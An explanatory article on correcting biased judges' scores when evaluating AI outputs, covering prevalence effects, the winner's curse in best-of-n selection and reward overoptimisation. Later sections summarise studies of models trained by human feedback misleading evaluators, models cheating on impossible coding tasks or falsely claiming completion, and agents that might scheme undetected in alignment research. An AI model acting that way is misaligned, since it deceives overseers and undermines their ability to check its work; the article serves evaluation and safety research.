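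This is a problem for correcting flag rates, which assumes constant sensitivity and specificity. Suppose half the outputs in an audit are unsafe, and a reviewer catches 90% of them and passes 95% of the acceptable ones. In her ordinary work, only 5% of outputs are unsafe, and her sensitivity drops to 70%. If her ability to distinguish unsafe from acceptable outputs is unchanged, the standard model of such decisions implies that her specificity rises to about 99%. She then flags 4.3% of outputs, slightly below the true 5%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the audit's error rates gives −0.9%, which the analyst would set to zero and so report that no outputs are unsafe.

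The opposite shift is also possible. People who classify items one at a time without feedback broaden a category as it becomes rarer, an effect Levari and colleagues called prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer might start calling mildly rude answers "harmful" once seriously harmful ones become rare. The flag rate would then understate how much the AI system had improved.

Feedback seems to determine whether people become more or less reluctant to report rare cases. In classification experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people became more reluctant when they learned after each answer whether they were right, and less reluctant when they did not. In search tasks, withholding feedback usually removed the added reluctance but did not reverse it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested whether both effects occur when people distinguish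 cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback made both experts and novices more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells, but without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting them shifted significantly.

All these tasks involve images, and reading an AI system's answer may be different. But the conditions are common in AI work. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that cancer might be present in 0.5% of breast-screening images but much more common among images referred after a suspicious first screening. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only outputs flagged by an automatic filter will see many more bad ones than one who sees a random sample.

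An audit should therefore not change the share of bad outputs in a judge's queue. An analyst who needs more bad outputs can wait until the judge has finished, then send the expert panel a larger share of the outputs she flagged and apply the usual weights.

### Attitudes and the work of correcting an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what affects people's willingness to correct an AI system. In their experiment, 2,784 people checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person saw ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

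Some of the results suggest that people's tendencies are stable. The first three suggestions were all correct for a random half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the other seven. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors, even though they had answered the attitude questions at least a week earlier. However, fewer than half of the participants had answered those questions, and each participant did the checking task only once, so the study can't show whether the same people would miss errors again. A developer could still use attitudes to AI to help predict a judge's bias.

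Changing the task can also change the bias. Beck and colleagues required a random half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions without making them better at spotting errors. An audit with only an "incorrect" button would therefore overestimate how many errors the same judges catch when they also have to supply the answer.

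A new AI version can have a similar effect by making different kinds of mistake. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. If four-fifths of one version's errors are confused digits and the rest involve the rules, people with these detection rates will catch 72% of its errors. If the next version has the opposite mix, they will catch 41%, although nobody's ability or attitude has changed. Training an AI system on people's judgements can also change the mix. An analyst who estimates sensitivity separately for each kind of error can recalculate the total for a new version if its mix of errors is known.

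### When judges learn about the correction

A judge who learns that her scores are being corrected may also adjust them herself, so that the correction applies twice. Suppose she overrates answers by 8 points, and the analyst subtracts 8 and tells her so. If she then makes a fraction *a* of that adjustment herself, the corrected scores will be 8*a* points too low. Without the subtraction, they would be 8(1 − *a*) points too high. When *a* is more than half, it is therefore more accurate to stop subtracting than to keep subtracting 8.

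A new audit will detect the judge's adjustment, but the problem can recur if she responds to each announcement. If she lowers her scores by 8 points, the next audit finds no bias and the analyst drops the correction. The bias then returns if she stops adjusting. A judge who resents the correction creates a worse problem, the escalation that Savage warned about. She adds 8 points to keep her final scores where she wanted them, the next audit finds a bias of 16, the analyst subtracts 16, and she raises her addition to 16. Her uncorrected scores rise by 8 points each round, while the corrected ones stay 8 points too high.

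The evidence on how people react is indirect because the experiments gave them feedback on their errors without any statistical correction. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report too many. In another experiment, people became more willing to report targets after researchers falsely told them that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses.

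The safest approach is to avoid training judges and correcting their scores at the same time. A developer who wants judges to improve can tell them about their biases, wait for their scoring to settle, and audit them again before correcting their scores. If the developer plans to use statistical correction instead, they can tell judges that scores will be adjusted, ask them to score as they normally would, and withhold each judge's bias estimate until the project ends. In both cases, having each judge score the same 20 outputs before and after being told would usually reveal a shift of 8 points, because the standard error of the change is about 2.5 points.

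## Selecting and training AI systems on corrected judgements

Developers may also generate several answers and release the one with the highest score, or train a system to produce more answers like it. A correction that is right on average can then fail, because the highest scores are partly due to judges' errors.

### The best of 16 answers

Suppose an analyst has removed the judges' average bias, so their errors average zero across a system's answers. Across those answers, true quality and the judging error specific to each answer both have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and the two are unrelated. Scores then have an SD of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points.

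A developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 SDs above the mean, so the winner's score is about

1.77 × 14.1 = 25

points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so they also contribute equally to this lead. The winner is therefore 12.5 points better than an average answer, and the other 12.5 points are error.

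Choosing by score is still worthwhile, since an answer picked at random would be no better than average. But the best of the 16 answers is on average 17.7 points above the mean, and judging errors make the chosen answer 5.2 points worse than the best one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that researchers have defined the overstatement in several ways. The winner's score exceeds its own quality by 12.5 points, but exceeds the quality of the best available answer by only 7.3. A developer who wants to know how good the released answer is needs the 12.5-point figure.

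Shrinking a score towards the mean, which corrects for noise in a single score, also corrects this estimate. Here the weight is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so the correction halves the score's distance from the mean. Answers that score 25 points above average are on average 12.5 points better than average, whether the developer found them at random or picked them for their scores. An analyst can compare two systems by their unadjusted average scores only if nobody selected the outputs by score.

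*SAGE* (2026), a method for optimising prompts, applies this kind of shrinkage to the changes it selects. It also gives a more general version, Tweedie's formula:

estimate of quality = y + s² × (slope of log f at y)

where y is the score, s² is the error variance and f is the probability density of scores over all candidates. Among high scores the density is falling, so the slope is negative and the estimate is lower than the score. In the example, y is the distance from the mean, the slope is −y/200 and s² is 100, so the formula gives y/2. It doesn't require quality to follow a normal distribution, but the errors must do so, and the analyst needs enough high scores to estimate the slope there.

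### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem with choosing the option that has the highest estimated value. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high.

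The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because a lucky error is then less likely to decide the choice. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.21 when they are 2 apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which replaced values of 0.22 and 0.05 from a faulty simulation, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

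Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice may be sound and only its estimated value too high. Moving all 16 scores halfway to the mean doesn't change which answer ranks first. But shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others, just as it can reorder reviewers with unequal audit records.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. They also scored the versions on 600 other questions. With 16 test questions, the winners' average advantage over the other versions in their round was 5.0 points higher than on the 600 questions. Shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points of the 600-question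 figure.

Repeated selection can make a system worse even when every accepted change looks like an improvement. Suppose each proposed change lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A loop that accepts any apparent improvement will accept 16% of these changes, and those will look like gains of about 1 point on average. This worry is realistic because only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's runs were real improvements after the first round.

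In these experiments, a computer marked the answers and the noise came from the choice of test questions, so using more questions helped. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. More questions would not remove an error that judges make on every question.

### Errors that the audit did not contain

Halving works only if the errors have the same distribution as in the audit. Rare, large errors can make it fail even without any training. Suppose judges overrate one answer in 100 by 60 points. A random audit of 50 answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer. But if a developer picks the highest-scoring of 200 answers, there is an 87% chance that the 200 include at least one overrated answer, and the developer will usually pick it. Its score will be about 60 points above average, so halving will put its estimated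 quality 30 points above average when it is hardly better than average.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem, in which a predictive model has a very low average error on past data but is badly wrong about a rare kind of case. An optimiser then chooses that case because the prediction looks so good. Hu and Tang's results were also somewhat sensitive to rare cases, as their normal model overstated how reliable the scores were when a few rewrites had extreme effects.

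Training can make the rare errors common. If it raises average quality by q points and the average judging error by e points, scores rise by q + e. Halving then predicts an improvement of

(q + e)/2

which is right only if q and e are equal. Suppose training raises quality by 2 points and error by 18. Scores rise by 20 points, and an analyst who halves the rise will report an improvement of 10. If all 20 points were real, the same analyst would report only half of them. The old audit can't show which of these happened, because it contains no outputs from the new system.

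### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training language models changed evaluators' errors. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. The question-answering model was trained separately with two reward models, one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on verdicts about similar reading questions. The reward for the programming model came from an automatic substitute for human checks.

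The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether outputs were correct. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers ten minutes per program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
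|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

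In the programming task, the evaluators' sensitivity fell from about 70% to 52%. An analyst who kept using the old figure could make the false improvement look larger. Suppose half the programs are wrong both before and after training, and evaluators always flag 30% of the correct ones. The share of all programs they flag then falls from 50% to 41%. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated share of wrong programs that falls from 50% to 27%, although the true share is still 50%.

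The experiment has serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passages. The code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

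Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as the reward increased. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

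Given the criticism, the published effects are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But the evaluators' verdicts were real, and their error rates changed when the system changed, which shows that an audit of one version can be invalid for the next.

### When AI systems do alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) apply a similar argument to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over this research, and each generation helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They argue that people could become wrongly confident that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them.

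The argument starts from the claim that alignment research includes questions on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes serious harm, so researchers have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues argue that although much of the work, such as writing code, seems easy to check, even these tasks involve many small judgement calls, and somebody still has to combine the results. If ten papers share a mistaken assumption, treating them as independent evidence will produce false confidence.

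They then argue that training agents on reviewers' approval increases the share of remaining errors that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 28 remain and reviewers catch about 9, or 33%. An analyst who still assumed that reviewers catch 74% of errors would conclude that they had missed about 3, when they had missed about 19.

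However, reviewers missed 26 errors before the training, so concentration by itself doesn't make the research worse. The argument also needs training to create new subtle errors, or people to trust the research more than its improvement justifies. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more trouble than with human research:

- Agents may make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect.
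- Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's errors.
- Agents may produce more work than people can review carefully.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Those figures show that agents produce misleading work, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch.

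Human research contains systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", a belief that later experiments and theory corrected. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is convincing for the final decision to release a system, but less so for the many intermediate results that researchers can test on existing models. Even then, success on weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones.

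Another reply is that developers could train agents on tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill to transfer. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure the transfer on tasks whose answers people can't check. Methods such as debate would still require some difficult judgements, and they don't properly combine evidence that shares assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem by giving agents completed research projects whose results were not in the agents' training data. The known results could serve as reference labels for measuring what reviewers miss.

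### Auditing during training

The most direct response to selection is to audit the outputs that the current system produces and the developer would use. In the best-of-16 example, an audit of 50 winners would show that their scores were about 12.5 points too high, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Each system needs a new set of reference labels, and experts may take longer to check these outputs because the outputs have already persuaded ordinary judges. Even then, the experts may be persuaded by the same features.

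A small audit can also be too noisy to assess one system. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions, which removed the average bias in the reported gains but left individual estimates off by about 6 points. If a developer used audits with that much noise to choose among ten equally good systems, the winner would look about 9 points better than it was. The final evaluation therefore needs audited items that were not used for training or selection.

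Re-estimating the correction after each training round keeps it closer to the judges' bias on the current system's outputs. Ordinary drift in that bias can go in either direction, but training pushes outputs towards whatever errors the last correction did not remove. If the bias rises by 5 points each round, a correction estimated in the previous round always leaves the scores 5 points too high.

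Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a similar approach, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in each of four rounds. Combining the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of using them, although the computation needed to train the reward model rose in proportion to the number of rounds. Performance gains diminished after three rounds, and the system still showed some overoptimisation, or exploitation of faults in the reward model, after four.

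Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges and treated its preferences as the truth. Their results suggest that new labels can keep a reward model closer to its judges' preferences. But new labels contain any bias the judges share, so re-estimation also needs reference labels.

A developer can instead penalise scores whose correction is uncertain:

penalised score = corrected score − k × SD of its error

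With k = 1, one error SD is subtracted from each corrected score, so an answer with a score of 75 and an error SD of 3 gets 72, while one with a score of 80 and an error SD of 10 gets 70. The penalty discourages a system from producing answers unlike those in the audit, but it also penalises answers that are unusual because they are good. A related method scores each output with several reward models and uses the lowest score, which requires running all of them. Neither method works well against a shared bias, because reward models trained on the same judges' votes may all make the same error, and the penalty will be small when they agree.

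Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a new instruction doesn't always produce a better system. Hu and Tang tried several stricter acceptance rules, including one based on shrinkage. Over a whole run, none of them reliably beat accepting any measured improvement, even though shrinkage made the estimates of individual gains more accurate.

The developer can also limit optimisation. Picking the best of four answers instead of the best of 16 lowers the error in the winner's score from 12.5 points to 7.3, but it lowers the winner's quality by the same 5.2 points. In training, developers commonly penalise the system for moving away from its starting point:

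reward = score − β × log(p₁/p₀)

where p₁ is the probability of the output under the trained model, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wolf and colleagues used a weak penalty of this kind and still found overoptimisation. Restarting each round from the original model was the more robust choice, but it limited how much the model could improve. Other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

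The right limit on optimisation depends on how quickly judges' errors grow compared with real quality, which a developer can't tell from the judges' scores. The developer can estimate the limit by auditing a fresh sample after each round and stopping when scores keep rising but the reference labels show no further improvement.
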